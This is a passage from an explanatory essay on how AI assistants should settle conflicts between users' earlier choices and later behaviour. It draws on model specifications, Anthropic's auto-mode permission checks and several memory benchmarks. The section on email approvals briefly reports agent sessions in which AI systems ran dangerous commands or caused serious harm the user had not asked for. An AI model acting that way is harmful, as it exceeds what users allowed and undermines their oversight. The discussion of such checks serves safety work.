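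Tonight's request for work messages is also explicit, so the model must choose between an earlier and a later explicit instruction. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes the February 2025 Model Spec as ranking explicit instructions above implicit ones at the same level of authority, and later ones above earlier ones. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the current version with its predecessor and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". If that order still holds, the user should get the messages.

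GPT may still mention the earlier rule. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that concern and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". An assistant that withheld work messages because it expected the user to regret reading them would violate this guidance.

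The principle that later instructions override earlier ones is harder to apply to a user who wrote, "Don't show me work messages after nine, even if I ask." This user has already decided how the assistant should treat later requests, so an assistant that honors the decision isn't relying on a prediction. If later instructions always took priority, the rule would fail whenever the user asked for work messages after nine. An exception for rules that explicitly cover later requests would solve this, provided that the user can still change the rule at a calmer time.

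In one of the Model Spec's examples, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. The agent asks because the user probably didn't anticipate the change when giving permission, even if they gave it recently. An assistant could likewise check before emailing an unfamiliar recipient.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* includes a commitment to optimize for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the company's products that does them no good. An assistant that followed this would not count winning back a reader with a gossip-filled briefing as a success.

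Anthropic gives its Claude models more room for judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith warn that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", but they favor clear rules when errors would be severe, when judgment may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All three reasons apply to the email rule: an assistant can't take back an email, habitual approvals are a poor guide to what the user wants, and a scammer would benefit if the assistant could reason its way around the rule. Judgment is much better suited to the briefing.

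The constitution doesn't equate helpfulness with "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user", and says Claude should care about people's "deep interests and intentions". It also says Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. These aims conflict in the case of the late-message rule. Reminding the user of the rule and then accepting their answer respects both fairly well.

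Both documents describe how the models are intended to behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

### Would a simple rule do?

A developer might prefer one rule for every conflict because users could predict it and engineers could easily check it. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried several such rules on TANGLE, a set of 541 conflicts between an assistant's stored memories of a user. They built each conflict so that the memories alone could not settle it.

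The "newest wins" rule always picked the latest phase in 121 cases in which someone kept changing their behavior back and forth, although the person had reversed course before. In 193 cases in which a preference depended on the situation, "majority wins" produced a tie 28% of the time and a margin of at most one memory 71.5% of the time, so one more memory could have broken a tie or created one. In the other 227 cases, a fixed ranking of sources always chose a winner, even when nobody knew which source was reliable. "Always ask" avoided false certainty but also held back advice that the assistant could safely have given.

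The running cases show similar problems.

| Rule | Unread briefing | Work messages at 10:30 p.m. | Email approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest wins | Stops after a few skipped days | Delivers them every time | Sends without asking |
| Majority wins | Depends on how far back it counts | Drops the rule after enough requests | Sends without asking |
| Explicit choice wins | Continues indefinitely | No answer, because both are explicit | Keeps asking |
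| Always ask | One useful question | A question every night | A second question about each email |

Ranking explicit choices first gives the right result for the email rule and is closest to OpenAI's approach. But it doesn't help when two explicit choices conflict, and it would leave a forgotten briefing running for years.

Yang and colleagues' alternative is the Conflict-Aware Action Policy (CAAP), which has two steps. First, the model notes what is uncertain and what information is missing, then picks one of six actions. Second, it writes a reply that carries out that action. It is instructed to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would have worse consequences.

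| CAAP action | How an assistant might use it |
|---|---|
| Commit | Keep asking before it sends email |
| Give conditional advice | Suggest a later cutoff if the user's working hours have changed |
| Clarify | Ask whether the user wants one work message or all of them |
| Verify | Confirm new bank details before paying a bill |
| Defer | Wait until the user returns from holiday to decide about the briefing |
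| Reversible trial | Pause the briefing for two weeks |

The model tended to choose suitable actions even without being told what type of conflict it faced. It favored reversible trials when behavior went back and forth, clarification or conditional advice when preferences depended on the situation, and verification when sources disagreed.

CAAP improved how well all three tested models matched their actions to the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 also covered more of what mattered to the decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered less, so its overall performance barely changed. GPT-4o asked better questions and stayed closer to the stored memories, but it still struggled most with back-and-forth behavior.

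The test's design tilts these results toward flexible policies in two ways. Every conflict in TANGLE is unresolvable, so a rule that always commits is bound to do badly. The scoring also rewards good questions, and the simulated users don't get tired of answering them. In practice, many conflicts are easy to resolve, and a fixed rule may handle those well. CAAP also gives the model an extra step to think, which may explain part of the improvement. There is still good reason to choose among several actions, because the running cases need different ones.

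### The unread briefing

For the briefing, pausing with advance notice is probably the best choice. The notice should appear where the user is most likely to see it. If the morning notification normally contains headlines, the notice should go there, so that people who read only the headlines will see it. It could read, "You haven't opened this for five weeks. I'll pause it on Sunday unless you tap Keep." It could also offer a Sunday edition.

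A user who reads only the headlines can then keep the briefing with one tap, and if a user has lost interest, the briefing will pause without them doing anything. A user who only half wants the briefing and never taps will lose it, but the loss is small and they can restore it. If the user hasn't opened the assistant for five weeks, the assistant should wait for them to return before drawing any conclusion.

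The assistant should keep the briefing's topics and schedule after pausing it, so the user can restart it without setting it up again. The assistant can mention the pause once, when the user next starts a conversation, but further reminders would be unwanted notifications just like the briefing.

Better still, the assistant could ask at setup, "Should I pause this if you stop opening it?" The user could answer while they were thinking about the briefing, and any later pause would carry out their explicit choice. But the default should be "no" for anything the user could be hurt by missing, such as a medicine reminder.

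### The late request for work messages

At 10:30 p.m., the assistant should usually remind the user of the rule in one sentence and show the messages if they still want them. It could ask whether they are looking for something in particular, since someone who needs one colleague's reply may not want to see the other forty messages.

If the assistant repeated the reminder every night, the user would soon learn to tap past it, as people do with permission prompts. After several late requests, the assistant should instead ask in the morning whether to keep or change the rule. If the user doesn't reply, the rule stays in place and they can still ask for messages in the evening.

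If a user has explicitly asked the assistant to be strict, the assistant should make it harder for them to go against their earlier choice, for example by imposing a delay they chose in advance. The user should still be able to override this in an emergency.

### Does approving every email amount to permission?

A user's habit of approving actions is weak evidence of permission, because people often approve things without reading them, as Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command suggests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls "approval fatigue".

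People who want fewer prompts often choose that explicitly when they can. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and 62% had either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. So an email user who has had an "Always allow" button for months and keeps choosing "Allow once" may well prefer to be asked. This is weak evidence, since someone who taps by reflex will also keep tapping the same button.

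Fatigue can also affect the choice to grant broader permission. A person who clicks "don't ask again" at the sixtieth prompt of the day may have thought about it or may just want to finish their work. Many of the rules that Claude Code users wrote were broad enough to allow almost any command. An explicit click gives the assistant better authority than a series of approvals does, but the assistant should ask for broader permission at a quieter moment and explain what it would cover.

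Anthropic made an automated check the default instead of individual approvals. In its experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%. The check blocked 800 commands that people had approved, and people blocked six that the check had allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people may use the two modes for different kinds of work.

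Anthropic also let users who had pinned a default setting keep it, while those who had set a different default might get a single question about switching. The automated mode ignores the broadest "allow" rules but leaves them in the user's settings, and they apply again when the user changes mode. Ignoring those rules narrows what the agent may do without a check, which needs less justification than widening it would.

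An automated check could help the email user by catching a forged invoice or a message to the wrong address. But it can't fully replace the user's approval, because people also refuse things for reasons other than danger. For example, many of the people in Yan's simulation who refused to let the agent post about their trip might have wanted to keep it private.

The better solution is to offer the user a narrower rule based on what they have approved. For example, the assistant could write, "You approved all 63 emails to your own team this month. Should I send those without asking and keep checking with you about the rest?" If the user ignores the offer, the assistant keeps asking. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* divides the work similarly. He lets the coding assistant work on his own code without permission prompts, but when it reviews other people's work on his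 behalf, he goes back to checking each review before it goes out.

The assistant can also help the user review the remaining approvals more carefully. It could present routine drafts together at noon, with anything unusual at the top, such as a new recipient or an attachment. People seem to look harder when they have something substantial to judge, as Claude Code users do with plans. Urgent emails would still need their own prompt, and the user might approve a batch of thirty drafts as reflexively as thirty separate ones.

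## How well do current assistants handle these conflicts?

An assistant has to notice that the user's behavior no longer matches their earlier choice, work out what the mismatch means, and act on it, for example by pausing an unread briefing or offering a narrower email rule. Five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) published between December 2025 and August 2026 cover parts of this task. On most of them, the best system earned about half of the available marks. Models were better at noticing a conflict than at responding sensibly.

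### The cyclist with a broken leg

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether models can tell when something they know about a user is out of date. AI models wrote the benchmark's 400 scenarios, and human experts checked them. In each scenario, the user says something about their life, and a remark in a later conversation implies that it is no longer true. The two conversations are placed among 48 unrelated ones, in a history of about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

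In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, they say they broke a leg playing basketball and ask how to recover. They don't mention cycling, but anyone who remembered the first conversation would realize that they can't be riding to work. Chao and colleagues then question the model in three ways, each time starting afresh:

- **A direct question.** Does the user still commute by bike?
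- **A question that assumes the old fact.** Since the user rides every day, can the model write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **An everyday request.** Can the model suggest how to get to work this week?

To pass, the model has to recognize that the user may no longer be cycling, challenge the false assumption, and suggest another way to travel.

In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, someone who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, which includes the cyclist, a change to something else makes the old fact untrue. Each pair of scores below lists the same-fact scenarios first.

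| Model | Direct question | Question assumes the old fact | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% / 25% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 42% / 23.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

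Gemini 3.1 Pro did best by a wide margin. When both remarks concerned the same fact, it recognized the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but only 30% if the question assumed the old fact was still true. For knock-on changes like the broken leg, its score fell from 69% to 14%. It often inferred that the user had stopped cycling when asked directly, but usually answered as if they still cycled when the question assumed so.

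People often make such assumptions when they talk to an assistant. Someone who hasn't opened their news briefing for five weeks might say, "Add some sports to the news I read every morning." An assistant with this weakness would add the sports without mentioning that the user hasn't been opening the briefing.

Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. A maintenance plan for an unused bike does no harm, although suggesting a cycling route for tomorrow would. The question is also evidence, because a person who says the user rides every day might know that the leg has healed. Chao and colleagues chose the dates so that the injury should still matter, but a model has to weigh that inference from the dates against a plain statement. Replies to the everyday requests also fail under the grading rules if they are too vague, so a model could lose marks for listing every way to get to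 work.

A more important limitation is that something has really changed in every scenario, so a model could pass every direct question by answering "that may be out of date". STALE therefore tests whether a model keeps relying on outdated information, but not whether it wrongly abandons information that still holds. A high score wouldn't show that an assistant can be trusted to leave a medicine reminder alone.

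The tested models are also no longer the newest. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in March, and Google and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. So the scores are better evidence of which parts of the task are hard than of how well today's best assistants would do.

### Having the evidence but not using it

Many assistants keep short notes on a user's history and look up the ones that seem relevant before answering, rather than rereading the whole history. Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems that work this way, all using GPT-4o mini to write the answers. Only LightMem scored higher than GPT-4o mini given the conversations themselves, at 17.8% against 8.7%.

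LightMem's first problem came when it stored the new information. It looked up related notes, and the outdated note was among the top three in 60.5% of cases. But it flagged only 3.3% of those outdated notes for updating, so the old and new notes both stayed in memory, with nothing to show which was current.

The second problem came when the model had to answer.

| Type of question | LightMem retrieved the new evidence | The answer was wrong despite this |
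|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77.5% | 56.1% |
| Question assumes the old fact | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| Everyday request | 67.8% | 78.6% |

Assistants get these conflicts wrong partly because a question about cycling resembles the old note about cycling more than it does a note about a broken leg. The outdated note came first in the search results for 88.2% of direct questions but only 25.5% of everyday requests. Most answers to the everyday requests were still wrong, so better search results alone would not have solved the problem. A stronger model than GPT-4o mini might make better use of the same notes, but CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues that settles conflicts as it stores new information, reached 68.0% with GPT-4o mini.

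Chao and colleagues also measured attention inside two Qwen models to see which earlier passages they drew on. When the models processed the later conversation, they paid little attention to the earlier one it contradicted. On everyday requests, the models tended to answer correctly when they drew relatively more on the newer conversation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the models chose between old and new information when a question arrived, rather than revising their picture of the user beforehand.

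An assistant that works this way could correctly tell a user, when asked, that they haven't opened a briefing since October, and then send another one the next morning.

### When there is no right answer

In STALE, the later remark is enough to resolve the conflict. For example, someone with a broken leg isn't cycling to work. Five weeks of unopened briefings are much less conclusive, so the assistant also needs to handle conflicts that it can't resolve from what it knows.

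TANGLE, the August 2026 benchmark on which Yang and colleagues tried out simple rules, consists entirely of such conflicts. Its 541 cases are of three types:

- **The preference depends on the situation.** Someone reads in depth in the morning but only wants headlines in the evening, and their request doesn't reveal which applies.
- **The behavior goes back and forth.** Someone starts an exercise routine with enthusiasm, lets it fade and starts again, then asks for help to "get my exercise routine working well".
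- **The sources disagree.** A written policy forbids something, but someone remembers being told about an exception.

Since no single answer is correct, Yang and colleagues score how the model handles the conflict, giving 0 to 4 points for each of five skills: noticing the conflict, explaining why it exists, matching its confidence to the evidence, asking a useful question, and sticking to the facts in memory. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, score every reply separately.

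Yang and colleagues tested five models: GPT-4o, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. Even when given all the relevant memories, the strongest model averaged less than 15 points out of 20. The five models' average score varied widely with the type of conflict.

| Type of conflict | Average score from GPT-5.4 | Average score from Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the situation | 14.8 | 15.0 |
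| Sources disagree | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Goes back and forth | 10.8 | 10.1 |

The models did worst on back-and-forth behavior because they scored only 0.7 to 1.0 out of 4 for matching their confidence to the evidence and about 0.7 for asking a useful question, though they scored about 3.5 for sticking to the facts. They accurately described how the person had kept starting and stopping, then recommended a fixed routine as though the person would stick to it this time.

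Across the whole benchmark, every model was weakest at asking useful questions. A useful question is one whose answer could change the recommendation. If a user has dropped and resumed the briefing three times and the assistant asks "Do you still want it?", the user may sincerely say yes but stop reading again after two weeks. Asking "What usually makes you stop reading it?" might reveal that the briefing is too long on workdays, which the assistant could fix.

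The scores are approximate because they depend on judgment. The two AI judges largely agreed about which replies were better, with a correlation of 0.84 between their total scores. Two people who scored a sample of replies gave scores within one point of each other 86% of the time, but one point is a quarter of the scale. Scores differ more between types than between judges, so the ranking of the types is more reliable than any individual score.

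Irrelevant memories made the models slightly worse at handling these conflicts. In a test with 60 of the conflicts, Yang and colleagues added up to six memories that were on a related subject but didn't help explain the conflict. With all six, the average total fell by 0.6 points when scored by GPT-5.4 and by 0.9 when scored by Claude Opus 4.7. The models noticed the conflicts almost as often as before, but their scores fell more for explaining them, judging how confident to be and asking a good question. After a year of use, an assistant will have far more than six irrelevant memories.

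### What memory systems lose

The results so far come from models that received every relevant memory. Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which a memory system first had to extract the information from about 65 conversations for each imaginary person. They then checked whether the conflict was still fully visible in what the system returned.

| Memory system | Conflicts fully preserved |
|---|---|
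| Letta | 91.7% |
| Mem0 | 69.1% |
| A-mem | 47.0% |
| MemOS | 46.2% |

Most of the systems failed to preserve a large share of the conflicts, and this could happen even when they kept plenty of accurate information. A system might store one source's claim but omit the source that disagreed, or keep the latest phase of someone's behavior but not the earlier reversals. With no sign of a conflict in the stored information, the model gives an answer that fits that information but doesn't address the conflict.

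When a memory system did preserve the whole conflict, models noticed and explained it about equally well, whichever system it was. So for those two skills, the systems differed mainly in how much they kept. But preserving a conflict is not enough, because models in the first version of the test had all the information and still asked poor questions.

A note such as "likes a daily news summary" would be useless for resolving the conflict over the briefing. The assistant needs to know that the user asked for the briefing in the spring, read it most mornings, and stopped opening it five weeks ago. It also needs to remember whether each fact came from the user's words or from a count of opens, since those deserve different amounts of trust.

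### Benchmarks that include behavior

STALE and TANGLE present everything as conversation or written notes. Two other benchmarks add records of what users did.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 56 imaginary users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. An agent has to order deliveries, choose restaurants and shops, and book travel for these users over a series of tasks. Between tasks, it receives new conversations and logs of what the user browsed, searched for, ordered and reviewed. Some of these records are irrelevant or misleading, and the users' preferences appear, change and disappear over time.

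In results published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing an average of 50.3% of the tasks when it could see the full history. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro each completed about 47%, and GPT-5 completed 44.1%. Chen and colleagues gave the agents four attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 66.4% of tasks but all four times on only 33.7%. This inconsistency would be a particular problem for a standing choice, which the assistant has to interpret again every day.

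The agents did worse when they needed to find missing information. In one task, the user has said that strong coffee suits them in the morning but they can handle only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. They later ask the agent to order coffee for a meeting on the 26th, without giving a time, so the agent should ask when the meeting is. On tasks like this, the Claude models averaged 27.4%, compared with 46.0% on the ordinary personalized tasks, and the DeepSeek models averaged 27.8%, compared with 44.1%. As in TANGLE, the agents often went ahead when they should have asked.

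The models also had trouble acting on preferences they already knew. When Chen and colleagues gave them a correct list of the user's preferences, the Claude models still averaged only 51.2% and the DeepSeek models 52.7%. Agents often picked popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user. An assistant could likewise estimate correctly whether someone still wants the briefing and still make a poor decision about it.

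VitaBench 2.0 comes closer than STALE to testing a conflict between words and behavior, but what its users do often matches what they say. In a published example, a user tells the assistant to choose watermelon-flavored fruit tea from now on, and orders one the next day. Other changes in preference show up only in behavior, such as repeatedly ordering vegetarian meals. But ordering a vegetarian meal is a much clearer signal than not opening a briefing. The overall score combines all these cases, so it doesn't measure how well agents learn from behavior alone.

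#### Instructions that should last and preferences that should end

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses records of more than a million real likes, views, skips and other actions on Meta's social media platforms over 30 days. GPT-5.5 used these records to build 200 detailed imaginary users, with messages, calendars and chatbot conversations.

Skips make up nearly 64% of the events. The researchers treated them cautiously, as Hu and colleagues did with unwatched television shows. They never drew a conclusion from a single skip, because the person might have been busy or scrolling quickly. Only a pattern, such as many similar skips in a short time, could count as a dislike.

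Claude Opus 4.8, working through the coding tool Claude Code, had the best overall score in August 2026, at 53.7%. GPT-5.5 was close behind at 53.4%.

In the first test, a user tells the AI in their feed to show more or less of a topic. The benchmark checks whether the AI's ranking of posts still follows that instruction after one day, three days and a week. All eight combinations of model and memory system scored between 72.6 and 77.5 out of 100, among the better results in the benchmark. The score gives more credit when the right posts are near the top, so it doesn't measure the share of instructions the models followed.

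The second task checks whether models stop using a preference that has expired, such as an interest in cruises after the trip is over. GPT-5.5 did best when it kept a written summary of the user, but it still relied on the outdated preference in 25.7% of its answers. The rate was 51.4% when it used Mem0 to look up separate facts, and 37% to 40% for agents that searched the full records themselves.

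GPT-5.5 scored 75.6 for following feed instructions with either way of storing memories. So two systems can be equally good at keeping an instruction that should last even when one is twice as likely to keep a preference that should have ended, and developers would need to test for both behaviors.

PersonaMem-v3 also tests whether an assistant speaks up at the right times without being asked, as it would need to do to bring up an unread briefing. When there was no reason to interrupt, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed silent 89.4% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 48.0% for GPT-5.5. But the Claude models also tended to stay silent when they had something useful to say. No system scored above 12.5% on deciding when to warn a user who seemed about to make a mistake, such as one who asks about a train to Newark, New Jersey, when their flight leaves from JFK in New York.

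#### Requests to forget

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, includes another kind of standing choice, in which some imaginary users ask the chatbot not to remember a preference or a piece of information. Later behavior could easily conflict with such a request. For example, someone who asks an assistant to forget that they like fast food may keep mentioning burgers, and the assistant shouldn't quietly relearn the preference.

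Most of PersonaMem-v2 tests whether models can infer preferences that people reveal in passing, such as a favorite food mentioned in an email a user wants help with. In December 2025, leading models got 37% to 48% of these questions right. Guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right. All the models tested were from OpenAI, including versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. These scores don't measure how often the models honored requests to forget.

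The models also had trouble telling a user's own preferences from someone else's. A user might paste in a friend's message or try out an invented example, and the model would take it as a fact about the user. An assistant could similarly mistake one person's behavior for another's if several people in a household use one account.

### How close do these tests come to the running cases?

None of the five benchmarks closely matches the running cases, although each covers something that an assistant would need.

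| Running case | Closest test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unread briefing | VitaBench 2.0's behavior logs | The logs mostly record things the user did, not weeks of doing nothing |
| Work messages at 10:30 p.m. | PersonaMem-v3's feed instructions | The instruction is about a feed, and the user doesn't ask to break it |
| Approving every email | TANGLE's cases about whether something is authorized | The sources disagree, but there is no run of approvals |

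In STALE, the later evidence is a statement about the user's circumstances, such as a broken leg, and common sense is enough to see why the old fact can't still be true. A model that is good at drawing firm conclusions from such statements might also draw one from an unopened briefing, even though the user gave no reason for not opening it.

TANGLE tests uncertainty, and some of its conflicts are about behavior, but its memories are written sentences that already describe what the person did and often hint at why. An assistant with only a log has to write that description itself from, for example, thirty-five times the user didn't open the news. It could easily write "lost interest in the news" when it knows only that the user stopped tapping. The disagreements between TANGLE's sources are also usually about facts, such as a bank balance, a lease or a medical instruction. Whether someone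 still wants to be asked before an email goes out is different because the user can settle it by deciding.

PersonaMem-v3's feed instructions come closest to testing conflicts between a user's explicit rule and later behavior. If a user asks for less celebrity gossip and then keeps tapping on it all week, a good assistant would remember the request and perhaps ask about it. The published score is an average over all the instructions, so it doesn't show how models handle such conflicts.

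Another task in the same benchmark would reward the opposite. Models rank posts for a user, and the right answer is the post that the user went on to engage with. A model that ranked gossip low for someone who had asked for less of it would lose marks whenever that user tapped on it anyway. The best score was 35.3 out of 100, but a higher score would not necessarily mean that the model served its users better.

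These records also may not show one person's change of mind. To protect privacy, Meta's researchers pooled the activity of about ten people with similar interests and drew each user's history from the pool. If a history contains likes on posts about running in the first week and skips of such posts in the fourth, they may have come from different people.

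## How could a model be trained to arbitrate well?

Training can't make up for information the assistant never kept, and most of the memory systems tested on TANGLE lost part of the conflict before the model responded. A developer therefore has to decide first what the assistant should record about each standing choice. The developer also needs examples that show what users really wanted, and a reward that doesn't favor making bad decisions look good.

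### Marking old information as doubtful

CUPMem, the prototype built by Chao and colleagues, reviews its stored entries whenever a new conversation arrives, before the user asks for anything that depends on them. A language model picks out statements that suggest the user's situation has changed. The system then searches for stored entries the change could affect, including those on other subjects, and the model gives each entry one of four marks.

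| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The entry still holds | A user with a broken leg still lives in Seattle |
| Stale | The entry no longer holds | The same user's plan to join a bike tour next week |
| Replace | A new fact takes its place | "Lives in Seattle" becomes "lives in Portland" |
| Unknown | The entry is unsafe to rely on, but nothing has replaced it | How the user with the broken leg gets to work |

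CUPMem keeps stale entries as history. If a later question assumes one of them is still true, the system blocks the assumption and answers from the current entries.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the improvement was uneven. It recognized about 90% of the changes when asked directly and rejected outdated assumptions in 75% to 78% of cases. It passed only 32% of the everyday requests when both remarks concerned the same fact, and 43% when the change was indirect. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 71% and 55% respectively just by reading the whole history. Strict grading explains only a little of this weakness, because when people checked a sample of other models' answers, the automatic judge had wrongly failed seven of 80 replies to everyday requests.

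CUPMem might also discard information that still holds, an error that STALE doesn't measure. Chao and colleagues warn that incorrect updates could lead assistants to overrule valid preferences.

"Unknown" describes the unread briefing well, but applying that mark to "ask me before sending email" would be dangerous, because an assistant that stopped relying on that rule could send email without asking. The marks should therefore apply to beliefs about what the user wants, while rules and permissions stay in a separate ledger like the one Tang and colleagues proposed. CUPMem sorts its entries into ten fixed areas of life, such as health and work, and has no place for rules or permissions.

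### Recording the evidence behind a belief

In HabitusMem, Lu and colleagues train a model to write the records. The model reads the user's history and current request, and writes a short list of beliefs for a second model, the agent, which answers the user or carries out the task. Each belief has four parts. A record for the briefing might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Wants a daily news briefing |
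| Evidence | Asked for it in April and read it most mornings, but has not opened the last 35 |
| Scope | Every morning |
| Status | Active |

The status can be active, superseded (the user now prefers something else) or retracted (the user has asked the assistant to stop using the information). A retracted claim may still be true. For example, someone who asks an assistant to forget that they love modernist architecture probably still loves it. HabitusMem has no equivalent of CUPMem's "unknown", so any doubt about the briefing has to appear in the evidence.

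Lu and colleagues trained the writer, a version of the open model Qwen3.5-9B, in two stages. In the first, it learned the format from 1,598 examples that a DeepSeek model had written about 799 imaginary users. They then used labels from PersonaMem-v2 to train it to put the preference that mattered for a request at the top of the list. In the second stage, they used this first version to help produce new examples, and trained the writer on four tasks together.

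| Task | What the writer practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | Turning a history and a request into useful records | 18,529 |
| State update | Revising stored records when new conversations arrive | 6,270 |
| Request projection | Selecting the records that a question depends on | 6,379 |
| Action projection | Selecting the exact details that a purchase or booking needs | 3,196, each used three times |

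They tested the writer with two agents. These are the results with the larger Qwen model as the agent:

| What the agent received | PersonaMem-v2 questions answered correctly | VitaBench 2.0, average score | VitaBench 2.0, tasks completed in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result from any other memory system | 48.9% | 31.4% | 10.0% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 32.9% | 13.1% |
| The history itself | 56.9% | 33.8% | 13.0% |

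On PersonaMem-v2, an agent using HabitusMem did nearly as well as one given the full history, with about one-sixtieth as much text to read. On VitaBench 2.0, a DeepSeek agent did better with HabitusMem than with the full history, averaging 35.7% against 31.2%.

#### Which parts helped?

The writer depended heavily on the user's request. Removing the request lowered accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 from 53.7% to 40.0% with the Qwen agent, and substituting an unrelated request was no better than removing it. Direct writing was the most important task for answering questions, and removing it lowered accuracy to 38.7%.

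Removing state update, the task closest to arbitration, changed accuracy little, raising it by 0.7 points with Qwen and lowering it by 1.1 with DeepSeek. This doesn't show that revising beliefs is unimportant, because HabitusMem rereads the history and writes a new list each time it is used, so it never has to update stored records. Lu and colleagues also trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

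A writer trained only on direct writing answered slightly more questions correctly (55.3% with Qwen) than the full version. But the full version scored higher on VitaBench 2.0, by 3.3 points with Qwen and 4.5 with DeepSeek. The full version's extra training tasks seem to help with actions that need exact details, such as the correct dog food size and address.

Recording the evidence, scope and status improved accuracy by 1.3 to 1.9 points over plain notes, but the main benefit may be that developers can see where a mistake happened. In ten short tests, a user had withdrawn a preference, and the writer correctly marked it as retracted every time. The Qwen agent answered correctly in only one test, and the DeepSeek agent in two. A withdrawn permission therefore needs software that blocks the action, because marking it as retracted may have little effect on the agent.

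HabitusMem can also miss evidence because it reads only part of a long history. In the PersonaMem-v2 tests, it kept the beginning and cut the end. In the briefing case, this would keep the user's request but lose the five weeks in which they stopped reading. The VitaBench 2.0 version kept the beginning and the most recent events, which suits standing choices much better.

### Who can say what the user wanted?

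Neither system learned from real users' decisions. Chao and colleagues' scenarios came from language models and human experts, and Lu and colleagues' labels describe imaginary people. To train an assistant for the running cases, a developer would need many examples in which someone knows whether the user still wanted their earlier choice.

Annotators could read a user's history and judge what the assistant should have done. This works when common sense settles the matter, as with the broken leg. But an annotator who sees thirty-five unopened briefings has to guess why the user didn't open them, and if five annotators agree, they may just be making the same guess. Developers also tend to drop cases that people disagree on, so the training data would contain few of the ambiguous conflicts the assistant most needs to learn about.

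**Simulated users** remove the need to guess what a user wants, because the developer decides it. They also let the model practice safely on rare or costly cases, such as a cancelled insurance payment. However, a simulation contains only the kinds of people its developer thought of. If the developer left out users who read only the headlines in the notification, the model would learn that silence means lost interest. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor say it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it.

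**Real users' fresh decisions** are the most direct evidence. They include answers to reconfirmation questions, restored permissions and canceled subscriptions. However, the people who make these decisions are not typical users.

| Decision | Who is missing | What a model might wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a reconfirmation question | People who ignore it, and people the assistant never asks | The habits of people who like answering questions |
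| Restores something the assistant stopped | People who don't notice, or want it only a little | That most of its stops were right |
| Cancels explicitly | People who have lost interest but not got around to cancelling | That everyone who hasn't cancelled is satisfied |

Suppose an assistant pauses 1,000 briefings, 300 of which the users still want. If one in five of those 300 users restores the briefing, the developer sees 60 restorations. If the developer counts the other 940 pauses as correct, the assistant's measured success rate will be 94%, when the true rate is 70%.

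Cancellations have the opposite gap. If Miller and colleagues are right that only 15% of people who would rather cancel do so in a given month, the training data would record most unwanted subscriptions as wanted. A model could become good at predicting who is organized enough to cancel while learning little about who has lost interest.

Reconfirmation is the easiest to improve. If an assistant asks only when it is unsure, it never finds out when it was confident but wrong. It could also ask a random one in fifty of the users it would normally leave alone, and the developer could count each of their answers fifty times. This corrects for asking those users less often, but the results may still be biased if the users who reply differ from those who don't.

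Some events make nearly everyone decide what to keep, as getting a new payment card does for subscribers. When people set up a new phone, the assistant could show them all their scheduled tasks and ask which to keep. It would ask everyone with a new phone, whether or not they had been reading their briefings. Requiring an answer for each task would reduce the number of people who skip the list, although some would tap through it without thinking.

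### Asking people about their own memories

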